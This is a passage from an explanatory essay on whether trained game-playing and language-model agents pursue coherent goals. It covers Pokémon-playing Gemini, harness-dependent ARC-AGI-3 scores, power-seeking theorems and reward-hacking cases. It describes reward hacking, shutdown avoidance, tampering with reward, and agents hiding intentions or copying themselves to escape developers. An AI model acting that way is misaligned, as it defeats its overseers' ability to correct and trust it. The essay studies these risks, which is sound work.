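The scaffold read the state of the game from the console's memory and passed it to the model as text. The model played about as well when Zhang removed the screen images. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reproduces Google's description of the rest of the scaffold. A summary replaced the record of recent actions every 100 turns, and a second copy of Gemini criticised the first one's play every 25 turns. The prompt also told the model to explore, so its exploration is poor evidence of curiosity.

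The agent used other copies of Gemini to find paths and solve boulder puzzles. These copies found routes of up to 150 actions by reasoning in text, without a search program like AlphaZero's. Google emphasises that the agent could change its goals at any time but generally pursued them for as long as necessary, through many intermediate tasks.

The model did not always pursue sensible goals. In a later remake of Pokémon Blue, the player has to bring a thirsty guard some tea. The original game contains no tea, but the model apparently relied on information about the remake and spent many hours looking for tea. False information could also spread through the summaries and lists of goals and might take a long time to correct. The prompt for the second run included an instruction to play as if new to the game, which seems to have reduced such mistakes.

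The agent's search for tea is compatible with a single objective, because an agent trying to finish the game would look for an item it wrongly believed it needed. Its behaviour when its creatures were low on health is harder to reconcile with a single objective. It repeatedly wrote that it needed to heal them or escape. Healing is often sensible, but during these episodes the agent sometimes stopped using its pathfinding tool, which would have helped it escape. It knew how to use the tool, because it used it well at other times.

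Google's report calls this state "panic", but the label describes the model's behaviour and doesn't establish that it feels anything. *PokeLLMon* (2024) had described something similar in Pokémon battles. When facing a powerful opponent, a language model would switch creatures turn after turn instead of fighting, especially when it reasoned in writing before acting. This is possibly because a language model continues whatever text it is given, so frightened-sounding text makes further frightened-sounding text more likely.

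The same tendency might explain Gemini's loops. When its record of the game grew far beyond 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the agent tended to repeat actions from that record instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal. Bakhtin and colleagues had noticed a related problem in dialogue, where one short or incoherent message made the next more likely to be short or incoherent.

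Newer models have continued to finish Pokémon games. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed. A finished game shows that the model and its scaffold could recover from their mistakes, but not how much each contributed.

### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 provides a cleaner comparison. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes it as a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which an agent has to work out the rules and the goal. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

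ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward notes it has selected. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse its earlier work. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Continuity between steps apparently mattered more than the amount of reasoning at each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect in July. In one game where no model on the leaderboard got past the first level, GPT-5.6 Sol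 solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history.

These scores measure the coherence of the model and scaffold together. An agent that loses its reasoning after each move may repeat an experiment or abandon a half-finished plan, even if its objective hasn't changed. Astra's lower score in the Standard harness therefore isn't evidence that it pursued a less unified goal there. The higher score also doesn't show that the network could pursue a goal consistently without the scaffold's help.

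Which score matters depends on the question. A test meant to predict a product's behaviour should run the product with the scaffold it will use, while a comparison of what two models learned in training should give both the same scaffold. TNW points out that a widely repeated comparison did neither, since it set Astra's 99.9% in the adapter against Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness.

The game-playing agents in earlier sections also relied on parts outside the policy, but those parts rarely changed between tests. Search was part of AlphaZero's design, and AdA stored its memory in its own network. Developers can quickly replace a language model's memory, so a claim that "the model" is coherent is incomplete unless it describes the scaffold.

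### Looking ahead in words

A language model's written reasoning can also show whether the model predicts consequences. In *TsuGO*, Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models Go problems in which the player must save or kill a group of stones. They turned each written answer into a tree of the moves the model considered, then measured how much of the analysis went to wrong first moves and how early the right one appeared.

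The models did compare moves and replies, but not very efficiently. Most searched more like a program without a trained network than like KataGo, a Go program that uses its network to guide its search. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 80% of the easy problems when it could choose from four candidate moves, and 19% of the hard ones when it had to find the candidates itself. The study did not include GPT-6 Astra or other models from the autumn of 2026, so its figures may understate what the best systems can do.

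Written reasoning is also imperfect evidence of how a model chose its move. Some of the companies release only a summary of the reasoning. Park and colleagues note that even a full account may be wrong, because models sometimes give reasons that did not produce their answer. The interventions on Leela's network and the Sokoban agent gave more direct evidence, since the researchers changed the apparent plan and saw the move change.

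### Keeping at it in a programming contest

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?*, asked language-model agents to write programs that would play games for them, rather than act directly in the game as agents do in Pokémon. The 12 games came from past university contests, and the opponents were 1,920 archived programs written by human contestants. An agent could face 128 chosen opponents in small matches, study the replays and revise its code, but the model's parameters stayed fixed. It could also test the code against all the archived programs up to 16 times.

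The best system, Claude Opus 5.5 with its own coding scaffold, reached first place in six of the twelve games. None of the seven systems did so in the other six, which mostly had longer rules.

Another model, GLM-5.3, persisted through setbacks in Dorado, a game of mining and combat. Its program started in 41st place. The agent found that several of its heroes were wasting effort by crowding into the same mine, so it spread them out. It then concentrated upgrades on two heroes, which moved the program from 14th to 3rd. When some later changes dropped the program to 46th and 43rd, the agent restored its best version before trying something else, and the program finished second.

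Each program was literally a collection of context-bound heuristics, such as a rule that allowed a counterattack only after sustained aggression nearby. The agent that wrote the rules changed them when they stopped helping. This is good evidence that the agent pursued one objective through setbacks, although the task stated that objective and the rankings regularly showed the agent's progress towards it. Gemini had no such feedback to show that the tea it was looking for didn't exist. Even with feedback, GLM-5.3 spent long stretches of three other games revising its program, only for the program to return to about the same strength each time.

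### Told to win, or trained to win

The agents in the contest and in Pokémon took their goals from text. If Zhang had told Gemini to catch as many creatures as possible, it would presumably have tried to do that instead. Persistence towards a stated goal is therefore evidence that a model can follow an instruction for a long time. We can infer little from it about what the model would pursue under a different instruction, just as we can infer little about the XLand agents' own objectives from the fact that they satisfied the formulas they received.

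A goal learned through reward is stored in the parameters, so it should persist when the prompt changes. The CoinRun agent kept running right without being instructed to. In a language model, goals from training and goals from the prompt are difficult to separate, because developers also use reinforcement learning to make models follow instructions. A model that obeys a prompt may therefore be doing what training rewarded.

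One test would be to train a language model to win a game, then ask it to lose. If it lost on purpose, training would have given it a skill it could use to win or lose. If it understood the request but kept winning, that would be evidence that the reward had instilled a goal, or at least a habit, of winning.

Training on games can produce such evidence only if we know what the training rewarded. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025), a Gemini-based agent, follows instructions in 3D video games. It first learned from human play and can then practise in new games, where Gemini sets tasks and scores its attempts. Later versions train on that experience. Because the reward is another model's judgement, an agent could raise it by appearing to succeed. In a related case from Dharna and colleagues' collection, game-playing agents sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside the game to feign success.

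*SPIRAL* (2026), by Liu, Guertler and colleagues, rewards the result itself. A language model plays simple games, including tic-tac-toe and a small form of poker, against a copy of itself. Moving first may be an advantage, so the method keeps a separate baseline for each role to avoid partly rewarding the model for the role it was given. If the first player wins 70% of games and loses the rest, its average return is 0.4 and its opponent's is −0.4. A win then counts as 0.6 above expectation for the first player and 1.4 for the second.

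Training on these games also improved the model's scores on mathematics tests, so it must have strengthened some reasoning that works outside the games. The improvement doesn't show whether the model acquired winning as a goal.

### Illegal boards in tic-tac-toe

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained three small language models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on tic-tac-toe and examined their internals. The models earned reward for each move that a tic-tac-toe solver judged legal or optimal, not for winning. Before this training, they found the best move in at most 8% of positions, even with help formatting their answers. Afterwards, they found it in 27% to 76%.

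Much of this learned ability depended on how the prompt presented the board. The strongest model chose the best move 73% of the time when the prompt described the position in ordinary sentences, but only 44% of the time when it showed the same position in a diagram made of keyboard characters. The lower score may come from misreading the board rather than from pursuing a different objective.

Rotating or reflecting the board also leaves each player's chances of winning unchanged, but the models picked corresponding moves on the original and transformed boards only a little more than half the time. This is weaker evidence of incoherence, because a position can have several equally good moves.

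Nagar and Tan also tested the models on boards that cannot arise in a legal game. Probes perfectly separated the activations for these boards from those for legal boards in every layer, so the networks represented the two kinds of board differently. The models still output ordinary moves for the impossible boards.

Sandmann and colleagues' forgotten chess puzzles revealed a similar gap between what a network contains and what it does, but in those puzzles Leela's network failed to play a better move that was available. On an illegal tic-tac-toe board, it isn't clear what response would be better. The prompt asked for a move, and training had never rewarded the models for objecting to the position, so a reward maximizer that noticed the board was impossible might also have played on.

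## What closed games can show about instrumental goals

None of the game-playing agents described so far tried to stop anyone from switching it off or interfered with its own training. A well-known argument predicts that capable agents with many different goals would do both, but Go can't test that prediction because no move in the game does either. Go is a closed game, meaning that its rules fix everything a player can affect.

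An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps the agent reach other goals. For example, a chess player who wants checkmate usually wants to keep the queen. Some means, such as resources and freedom of action, help with many goals. On the podcast AXRP, Alex Turner says that for any two goals you imagine, an agent that dies can achieve neither, while one that becomes faster can probably pursue both better. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would therefore seek the same means.

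Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this idea combines the claim that certain means would help with many goals and the claim that agents will pursue those means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

### Two doors

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved that a version of the argument holds for optimal policies, which earn the highest possible return for a given reward.

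Suppose an agent must choose between two doors and can't come back. Door 1 leads to outcome A. Door 2 leads to a room where the agent can choose outcome B, C or D. The agent stays in its outcome forever and cares only about its average reward in the long run, so rewards along the way don't matter. We don't know what it is rewarded for, so we draw a reward for each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best, so with probability 3/4 the best one is behind door 2 and an optimal agent chooses that door.

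The result doesn't depend on drawing rewards at random. Suppose the four rewards are 10, 3, 2 and 1, but we don't know which outcome has which. There are 24 ways to assign them. The 10 goes to A in 6 of these and to an outcome behind door 2 in the other 18. Turner and colleagues likewise take any reward function, shuffle its rewards among the states, and check which choice is optimal under each version. If the long-run outcomes of one choice include a relabelled copy of the other's, the choice with more outcomes is optimal under at least as many versions as the other.

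They define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\* is the highest return available from s, γ is the discount factor, and E averages over the possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s at the start, because the agent has no control over it. The fraction keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If every reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, outcome A has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The room behind door 2 has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws. (This equals the probability above because, with these uniform rewards, the chance that A's reward falls below the best of the other three is the same as the average of that best reward.)

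An agent that is shut down can do nothing afterwards, so shutdown leads to only one outcome. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man's maze and ghosts, but not its score. In their example, going left leads to death and a final "game over" state, while the other directions keep thousands of long-run outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, although few of them resemble Pac-Man's real score. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but did not prove, that far-sighted optimal policies tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents.

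### Why the theorem doesn't describe trained agents

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The version used above also assumes the agent is far-sighted. An agent that cared only about its next step would compare only what lay just inside each door, so door 2 would have no advantage.

Even an optimal agent won't always choose the state with more power. Suppose one road leads to a place where the agent can reach three outcomes, and another leads to a place where it can reach only two of those three, but more directly. With the same uniform rewards, the first place has a power of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But the direct road is better whenever one of its two outcomes is the best of the three, which happens two-thirds of the time.

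The largest gap is between optimal policies and learned ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal, and one of their examples shows why this matters. One branch leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. The other leads to three, but reaching two of these requires one particular action each, out of 10^(10^10) possible actions. An agent that explores by trial and error will find both outcomes on the smaller branch and almost certainly only one on the larger, so the smaller branch gives it more usable options. Reward can also be out of reach in practice, as with the glitch Turner imagines in StarCraft II, which training would never find.

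An extension of the theorem deals with learned goals. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramár argued in 2023 that an agent that has learned a goal compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. The goal no longer has to be the training reward, but the agent must still pursue some goal for the argument to apply, and an agent made up of context-bound heuristics may not.

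Thorstad objects to the counting itself. Someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street could also rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffled the person's values among these four outcomes, most versions would favour a crime, but we would learn very little from this about what the person will do. Training doesn't shuffle rewards at random either. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to choose a good reward, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

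The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things like counting sheep. If door 1 led to ten such states, the best outcome would be behind it with probability 10/13. Either developers could make agents safe by adding Dreamland, or a sensible agent would notice that Dreamland's states are much alike, in which case the number of states was a poor guide from the start. This is a strong objection to treating the proportions as forecasts, but a weaker one to the informal point that an agent can't achieve much after shutdown.

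### Means inside and outside the game

Closed games contain many instrumental goals. Material helps a player win at chess, and gold helps in Dota 2. In StarCraft II, a player who has more units and controls more of the map has more ways to attack and defend. We can watch whether agents pursue these goals and what they give up for them.

The games exclude the means that people worry about most:

- **The agent's own shutdown.** Losing a king or a hero isn't shutdown, because the same network can play the next game.
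- **Its reward channel.** No move changes how the training code records a win.
- **Its training.** The agent's actions affect what it learns, but it can't inspect or edit the learning process.
- **The people running it.** They are not on the board, and the agent has no way to persuade or obstruct them.

Like shutdown, death in Pac-Man ends the agent's chance to earn more reward in that game. But an agent can learn to avoid ghosts without representing the computer it runs on, so its survival in the maze is only indirect evidence of how it would treat an off switch.

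Games may also lack the opportunities that make power most attractive. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a qualified version of instrumental convergence and argues that the idea predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A player facing an equal opponent rarely has that chance until the game is nearly over, and by then it can just win. Agents outside games, including some that recently acted outside a test environment, can have more to gain from power.

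### Making gold useless

It is hard to tell from ordinary play whether an agent pursues something because it is useful for a further goal. Suppose one StarCraft agent gathers minerals because it predicts it will need them to build an army, and another gathers them whenever a worker is idle because it did this in games it won. Minerals buy armies in every training game, so training strengthens the behaviour in both agents.

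*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows the problem in the earlier keys-and-chests game, where the agent uses up keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. It compares the goal of opening chests with a proxy goal of opening chests and also collecting keys for their own sake. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, the two goals lead to similar behaviour because both give the agent a reason to collect every key and then open chests. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, an agent with the proxy goal takes long detours to collect keys it can't use.

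Suppose each pickup or chest takes 10 steps. An agent whose only goal is to open chests collects three keys and opens the chests at steps 40, 50 and 60. An agent that also has the goal of collecting every key picks up all ten first and opens the chests at steps 110, 120 and 130. If each chest is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.99 per step, their returns are about 1.82 and 0.90. The difference between their returns would have been smaller in the training levels.

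We can separate the two explanations by making the means useless. In a game with gold, we could close the shops, leave the agent's parameters unchanged, and see whether it still collects gold. If it stops, it probably collected gold for what it could buy. If it continues, it may be following a habit or valuing gold for its own sake. To tell these apart, we could move the gold somewhere that requires an unfamiliar route. An agent that values gold should look for a way to reach it, while one following a habit tied to the usual places should fail to reach it.

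The test works only if the agent can see that the shops are closed. Otherwise, it may keep collecting gold because it wrongly expects to spend it later. Collecting must also keep the agent from doing something more useful, since an agent with nothing better to do loses nothing by picking up useless gold. Finally, the training reward can't include gold. OpenAI Five earned reward directly for gaining gold, so if it kept collecting after the shops closed, it could still be maximizing its training reward. AlphaStar would be a better subject because it earned no reward for resources as such.

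Langosco and colleagues came close to running this test with an agent that gathered every key even when half were useless. They suggest that it learned to collect keys partly because keys were a less sparse target than chests. The result is good evidence that the agent was not flexibly pursuing keys as a means to opening chests. But it had trained only where keys were scarce, so it had no reason to learn when to stop collecting them.

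A second experiment shows how much such practice matters. Shah and colleagues describe a game in which an agent gathers apples while monsters roam the level. The agent can pick up shields, and when a monster hits a shielded agent, the monster and the shield are destroyed. Once the monsters are gone, shields are useless. In 200-step episodes, an agent trained on 25-step episodes collected more shields and fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step ones. Training on 100-step episodes was enough to fix this, because that agent had already encountered situations without monsters.

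The agent with 100-step training passes the useless-shield test, but this is weak evidence that it understands what shields are for. It could have learned one habit for levels with monsters and another for levels without them. The test would be convincing only if the agent stopped collecting something that had always been useful in its training.

AlphaZero, which sometimes gave up pieces for a long-term advantage, comes closer to passing this test. Its training included many positions where material mattered less than usual, but its search also compares the consequences of keeping and losing a piece in the current position. This lets it stop pursuing a means that no longer helps, as long as its value function rates the better position higher.

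Thorstad doubts that failures like the one with keys will carry over to language models. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o about collecting keys without opening chests, and it answered that this would be counterproductive. But a model that can explain a mistake may still make it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent in a small world where it needed a key to unlock the door to its goal. The agent succeeded every time, but when the researchers added a goal-like object that had no use, the object systematically influenced the agent's behaviour. They conjecture that the model had learned to associate objects such as keys with progress in games, and that its instructions did not fully suppress this association.

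### The boat that circled for points

Two well-known cases seem to show agents going beyond what a game was supposed to allow. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People usually try to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect progress in the race.

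The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just after they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It still scored about 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have earned by completing the course normally.

The boat shows that training can produce a better way to earn the actual reward than the one the designers had in mind. Its behaviour clearly fits the training reward better than the intended task. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, lost reward by running past the coin.

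The case is weaker evidence that the agent sought the reward signal itself. OpenAI says the agent put acquiring reward signals ahead of other measures of success, but it never had to choose between the signal and the targets, because the game correctly counted the targets it hit. The agent also didn't need to compare circling with finishing the race, because each successful loop would have strengthened the actions that produced it.

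One version of the useless-gold test would stop the targets in the lagoon from reappearing. An agent that planned for points should then leave and look for targets elsewhere on the course, while an agent with a habit of circling might keep circling. OpenAI's post doesn't report such a test.

### Ramps, boxes and faulty physics

The other case provides better evidence about instrumental goals. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated 3D world. At each step the hiders received +1 if they were all out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The agents could move boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but they received no reward for doing so.

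At first the seekers chased the hiders. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders were taking the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them there. The hiders did much of this work in the first 40% of each game, when the seekers couldn't move and nobody received a reward.

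Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers found a flaw in the simulation. An agent could apply force to itself even when it wasn't touching the ground, so if it stood on a box and held it, the box moved too. The seekers used a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then "surfed" it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their shelter.

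Using tools and denying them to opponents were therefore only means to an end in this game. Agents learned to do both from a simple reward for seeing opponents or staying hidden, which supports the claim that training selects for useful means without anyone rewarding them directly. This doesn't show that the agents worked out in advance what a ramp or a locked box would do for them. We would expect the long sequence of stages if training gradually reinforced whatever worked against the current opponents.

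Further tests give some reason to doubt that the agents had a general understanding of their tools. Baker and colleagues trained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks and compared them with networks that started from scratch. The experienced agents did slightly better on three of the tasks. But they learned to build a shelter around a cylinder slightly more slowly than the new networks, although they had built shelters in millions of games. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too closely tied to the original game to reuse easily. The evidence is modest, because the researchers had reset the last layer of each network, which may have removed part of the skill.

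Box surfing also stayed within the game, because it used a flaw in the simulated physics. The agents had no information about which movements the designers intended, so they couldn't distinguish surfing from any other legal move. The same is true of another trick that Baker and colleagues report, in which hiders ran away from the play area behind a shield of boxes. To discourage this, the researchers gave agents a penalty of −10 for going too far outside the area. This changed the agents' rewards within the simulation, but they had no access to the penalty's code.

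Dharna and colleagues distinguish between gaming a training signal, as the boat did, and breaking the intended constraints of an environment, as the box surfers did. Their collection contains 26 cases from many kinds of machine learning, so these two are not isolated. But they selected surprising cases, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often trained agents behave this way.

### How much the silence tells us

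The absence of shutdown resistance, reward tampering and manipulation in closed games supports neither the view that the agents that play them are harmless nor the view that they are hiding something. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a Go program would resist shutdown if it could, and we then watch it play a thousand games without any sign of resistance. Our estimate should stay at 50%, because the program would have played the same moves either way.

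Closed games still provide some evidence about instrumental goals. The hide-and-seek agents learned to collect tools and keep them from their opponents, although they received no reward for doing either. If controlling an off switch had helped them win as reliably as controlling the ramps did, training would probably have strengthened that behavior too. The agents could have learned it as a habit, without understanding shutdown or valuing their own survival.

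Whether an agent acts from habit or chooses its means flexibly matters when it encounters a new kind of off switch. An agent with only learned habits has no particular reason to protect itself from a switch that never appeared in training, though it might respond to one that looked familiar. An agent that predicts consequences could recognise the threat to its goal the first time it saw the switch. The key collectors looked much more like agents acting from habit. AlphaZero's search can reassess a means in each position, but only if that means exists within the game.

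## How far the evidence carries beyond games

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models that write software, use computers and advise people about their health. We can't simply apply the results from games to these models, because some of the differences between these tasks and games make a unified reward maximizer more likely and others make it less likely.

### What changes outside games

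AlphaZero could earn reward only through the result of a game. A language model may earn it for a correct proof, a program that passes its tests, or an answer that another model rates highly. A proxy as crude as "go right" would fail on most of these tasks, so varied rewards discourage the narrowest habits. But each task comes with an instruction and a grader, so varied training could favour an agent that follows instructions or one that tries to satisfy graders. Both agents earn the same reward where the graders are accurate.

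Long tasks favour agents that notice their mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time but cannot recover from errors will finish 37% of 100-step tasks and about 0.004% of 1,000-step tasks. An agent that makes occasional errors but reliably finishes the longer tasks must be correcting itself. It may still do so by habit, as OpenAI Five may have done when it fell behind and began to avoid fights.

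Researchers can also repeat a task and see whether the agent fails in the same way each time. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 10. An agent that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, and so does an agent that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half. Statisticians call the first agent's consistent error bias and the second agent's scattered error variance. An agent pursuing a wrong goal should mostly show bias, while an agent without a stable goal should show more variance. But bias alone is weak evidence of a goal, because an agent acting from habit can err just as consistently.

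AlphaZero's inputs describe a board and contain nothing about its training, whereas language models have learned from text about neural networks, rewards and AI companies. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann call a model's ability to apply such knowledge to itself "situational awareness". They asked an early version of GPT-4 questions about matters such as its own architecture and training, and it answered 85% correctly.

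This knowledge makes it more plausible that an agent would pursue reward itself. Ngo and colleagues worry that a model could behave well most of the time and exploit flaws in its reward only where it predicts that nobody will notice. But an agent can behave differently during a test without understanding what a test is. Ngo and colleagues also describe simulated organisms that evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards.

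Pretraining on human text can make a model either more or less likely to behave like a reward maximizer. It gives the model concepts such as reward and honesty before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen a motive that the model already represents. But it also supplies much of the model's behaviour, so reward accounts for less of it. AlphaStar's imitation of human players had a similar effect on a smaller scale.

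Finally, most game agents had stopped learning by the time outsiders played against them. One team beat OpenAI Five ten times because the agent couldn't learn from its losses. An agent that learns during use could correct such a weakness, but it couldn't undo any permanent damage from its mistakes. It would also have more time to discover ways of earning reward that its designers didn't intend.

### Learning mainly from experience

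David Silver, who played a central role in AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that game agents did not carry over to the real world because games are closed problems with a single, precise reward. Real problems are open-ended and have many rewards that seem poorly defined. Language models cover far more tasks because people have written about so many of them, but Silver and Sutton doubt that imitating people can take an agent far beyond what people already know. They want agents to keep learning while in use.

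Silver and Sutton propose agents that learn from a stream of experience lasting months or years. The agents would act through software and instruments as well as conversation, and their rewards would come from the results of their actions. At present, an expert often judges a model's answer before anyone has tried it. They would rather base the reward for a cake recipe, for example, on a report from someone who has eaten the cake.

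A user would still need to direct such an agent. Silver and Sutton suggest using a neural network as the reward function, which would combine measurements to suit the user's goal and adapt to the user's feedback. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps.

Suppose the reward is 0.5 for every thousand steps and 1 for every hour of sleep. A run before dawn that adds 4,000 steps and shortens sleep by an hour changes the total reward by 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent recommends it. The user then complains of exhaustion, and the system raises the reward for an hour of sleep to 3. The same run now changes the total reward by 2 − 3 = −1, so the agent stops recommending it.

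The agent could also learn a world model, which predicts the effects of its actions and the resulting reward. A health assistant might use it to compare recommending a gym with recommending a podcast. Like MuZero, the agent would choose actions by predicting reward because its designers built it to. Its predictions might be least reliable for behaviour it hasn't tried. Silver and Sutton expect the agent to keep correcting its model, which should work well when a wrong prediction does little harm.

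The best existing example of reinforcement learning beyond games in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves mathematical theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. But AlphaProof worked with a formal proving system, which can check each step exactly, so its task is more like Go than like improving someone's health.

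Both researchers have since founded companies. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* links Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, to the 2025 proposal. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and has hired three people who worked with Silver on AlphaStar. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Neither company appears to have released such an agent, so the debate about how one would behave still rests mostly on arguments.

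### Byrnes's objection

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies this kind of reinforcement learning, accepts much of the forecast but thinks the plan for directing these agents would fail. He expects future powerful AI to have more in common with MuZero than with today's language models, and says no one knows how to make such agents care about human welfare.

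A reward can favour behaviour its designer never wanted. If an agent's reward depends on a user's fitness, the best plan might be to force the user to exercise. The designers could add a penalty for signs of distress, but the agent would then have reason to look for the best plan that avoids the penalty.

Goal misgeneralisation is a separate problem. An agent that plans ahead usually judges its plans with a learned value function, which may disagree with the reward in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes compares this to a person who avoids an addictive drug because they judge the plan by their present values, even though the drug would strongly activate their brain's reward system. Some people with addictions take medicine that blocks the drug's effects. We may admire this in a person, but an agent that altered its own reward to protect its current goals would be hard for programmers to control.

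Developers usually deal with both problems by watching what an agent does, changing the reward or the environment, and training it again. Byrnes expects this to work until agents become good enough at planning to anticipate the correction. An agent could then hide its intentions or copy itself elsewhere before the developers noticed anything wrong.

Silver and Sutton's system would use the user's feedback to improve the reward. Byrnes replies that feedback can only select from the reward functions the system can express. If all of them would lead a powerful agent to do something dangerous, careful selection doesn't help. That follows, but he supports the claim that they are all dangerous with examples of bad rewards, which cannot rule out a good one. He himself thinks a safe reward function and training environment probably exist.

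In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gives a more general reason for pessimism: programmers write reward functions in code, not natural language. Using a neural network that reads the user's messages to assign rewards might narrow this gap, but agents can exploit a learned judge too. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that people rewarded for grabbing a ball. It learned to place itself between the ball and the camera, which made it look as though it had grabbed the ball.

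Results from games support parts of Byrnes's argument. The boat in CoastRunners exploited its reward, and several maze agents pursued proxies. His prediction that agents will deceive their developers goes beyond this evidence, because the agents had no way to do so in closed games.

Byrnes thinks an agent may want whatever triggers its reward without wanting the reward signal itself. He imagines an agent that gets reward whenever someone presses a button on a wall. The agent would probably want the button pressed and might seize control of it. But it would not necessarily open the wall and connect the wires directly, because that would bypass the button it cares about. One commenter thinks a slightly smarter agent would trace the wire to its own reward. Byrnes answers that the agent could understand how the wire works without wanting to use it, just as people can understand how an addictive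 drug works without wanting to take it. If the agent tried the wire once, however, the reward would probably teach it to do so again.

This agent resembles Turner's trash-collecting robot, which has no reason to press its own reward button. Byrnes is not reassured, because an agent that takes control of the button may harm people whether it cares about the button or the reward.

### Habits, goals and high scores

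Turner's argument suggests that a trained policy may remain a collection of learned responses, each strengthened in the situations where it earned reward. A commenter on Byrnes's post similarly imagines agents with many attractions and aversions that don't necessarily produce coherent behaviour in new situations, and notes that many human values seem to work this way even though people are fairly intelligent. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence alone produces a single objective, but it doesn't show what much longer or more varied training would do.

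Byrnes replies that situations don't stay new for an agent that keeps learning. Once the agent has acted in a situation, the reward can change how it responds next time. He allows exceptions for irreversible actions and for situations the agent deliberately avoids. An aversion can therefore survive because the agent never tests it, as when OpenAI Five's heroes learned to stay away from Roshan.

Ngo and colleagues expect future models to learn internally represented goals. A policy has such goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes it favours. These outcomes need not include reward, and the network need not store them in a separate component. The researchers argue that such goals could apply far beyond the tasks the models were trained on.

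Varied training gives some reason to expect this, because a network that faces thousands of tasks can reuse one method of planning towards a goal. Learning a separate habit for each task would require much more from the network. AdA's use of earlier trials and the Sokoban agent's plans show that training can produce parts of this ability without a supplied search procedure. Neither agent shows that a network will settle on one goal across all its tasks, because AdA received a new goal each time and the Sokoban agent had only one kind of puzzle to solve.

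Even if we knew that an agent had a goal, its training might be compatible with several. Kokotajlo (2025), in *AI Goals Forecast*, considers what might motivate Agent-3, an imaginary AI researcher in the scenario *AI 2027*. He lists six possibilities:

- the goals in its written guidelines
- its developers' intentions, even where the guidelines say something else
- a distorted version of the guidelines or intentions
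- reward, or a high score on whatever the training measures
- proxies for reward, including widely useful means such as knowledge and power
- other goals, perhaps absorbed from human text

Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and the grader counts how many tests the program passes. If all the tests are correct, an agent that follows its guidelines and one that wants a high score will both repair the program, so even a million such tasks wouldn't help us tell them apart. If a test is faulty, the first agent might report it, while the second might make the program give the wrong answer the test expects.

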